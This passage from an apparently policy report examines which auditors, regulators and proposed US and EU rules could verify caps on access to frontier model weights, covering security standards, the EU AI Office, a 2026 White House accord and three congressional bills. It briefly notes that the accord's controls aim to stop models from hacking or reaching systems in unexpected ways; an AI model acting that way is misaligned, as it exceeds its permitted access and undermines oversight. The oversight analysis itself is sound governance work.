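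This is a good argument against a low cap on authorized users, but not against a cap on effective access. A developer could meet that cap by removing people's access or by building a better barrier. The auditor would have to test the barrier, because permission records can't show whether a chip leaks.

### Auditors under existing security standards

To check a cap, an organization needs access to permission records and a mandate that covers weights. Security auditors often have access to the records. For SL3, RAND refers developers to NIST SP 800-171, the requirements for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified US government information. It also refers them to Level 3 of the US Defense Department's CMMC program, which was still in development in 2024 and requires a compliance assessment.

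Both standards exist to protect government information, so an assessment wouldn't necessarily include the systems that hold a developer's weights. RAND borrows their security measures but says it doesn't mean to imply any compliance process. Commercial audits such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 also cover access controls, but the company helps define their scope. An auditor might check that a manager approved each listed user without asking who can act as one of those users. A standard certificate therefore isn't evidence of a full count, though a developer could hire the same auditors to do one.

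### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has a clearer mandate. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. This duty plainly includes protecting weights from theft.

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand any information it needs to assess compliance, which could plausibly include permission records. If documents aren't enough, the Commission or independent experts it appoints can evaluate the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The wording of this evaluation power fits tests of a model's behavior better than a search of a company's identity system, so a developer might contest a request to rebuild its access graph.

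The EU's code of practice lets each developer set its own limit, so the office also has no number to enforce. The office could ask a developer what limit it chose and whether it counted people with indirect access.

### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump in which they promised to hire outside auditors. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the auditors are supposed to assess whether the companies' internal controls work. These controls cover models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems. The listed purposes don't include protecting weights from theft.

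In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The auditors might still examine part of the access graph. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." To check this for agents inside a company, an auditor would need to know which systems the agents can reach, and those could include the ones that hold the weights. This check wouldn't cover the company's human staff.

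*白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor under the agreement are not yet fully defined. The companies therefore have some room to add weight security. Even if they did, an auditor could see only the records that each company agreed to show.

### Evaluators under proposed US laws

California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but doesn't require an outside audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that how California applies the law may matter elsewhere too.

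Three proposals in Congress would give outsiders a larger role. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | Government power over releases |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Could block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Would have to approve advanced models before release |
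| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Could block dangerous models |

The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside companies, where they would be well placed to take exports and run tests. But their stated job is to test models before deployment, which doesn't require permission records. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties but doesn't mention weights. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force, and they don't discuss weight security in any of the three proposals.

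The original July version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. They would also have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they follow the framework. Both requirements would apply to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.

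For the largest companies, the July bill adds a review by a licensed verification organization, which would judge whether the framework is adequate as well as whether the company follows it. To get a license, the organization would have to submit its proposed metrics and methods to the regulator, and these could include an effective count.

The yearly audit, by contrast, would hold each developer only to its own framework, so a developer that promised no cap couldn't fail the audit for giving too many people access to the weights. Under the July version, the regulator could have included a cap in the minimum requirements for frameworks. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, as Hashim and colleagues point out, which makes a federally required cap less likely.
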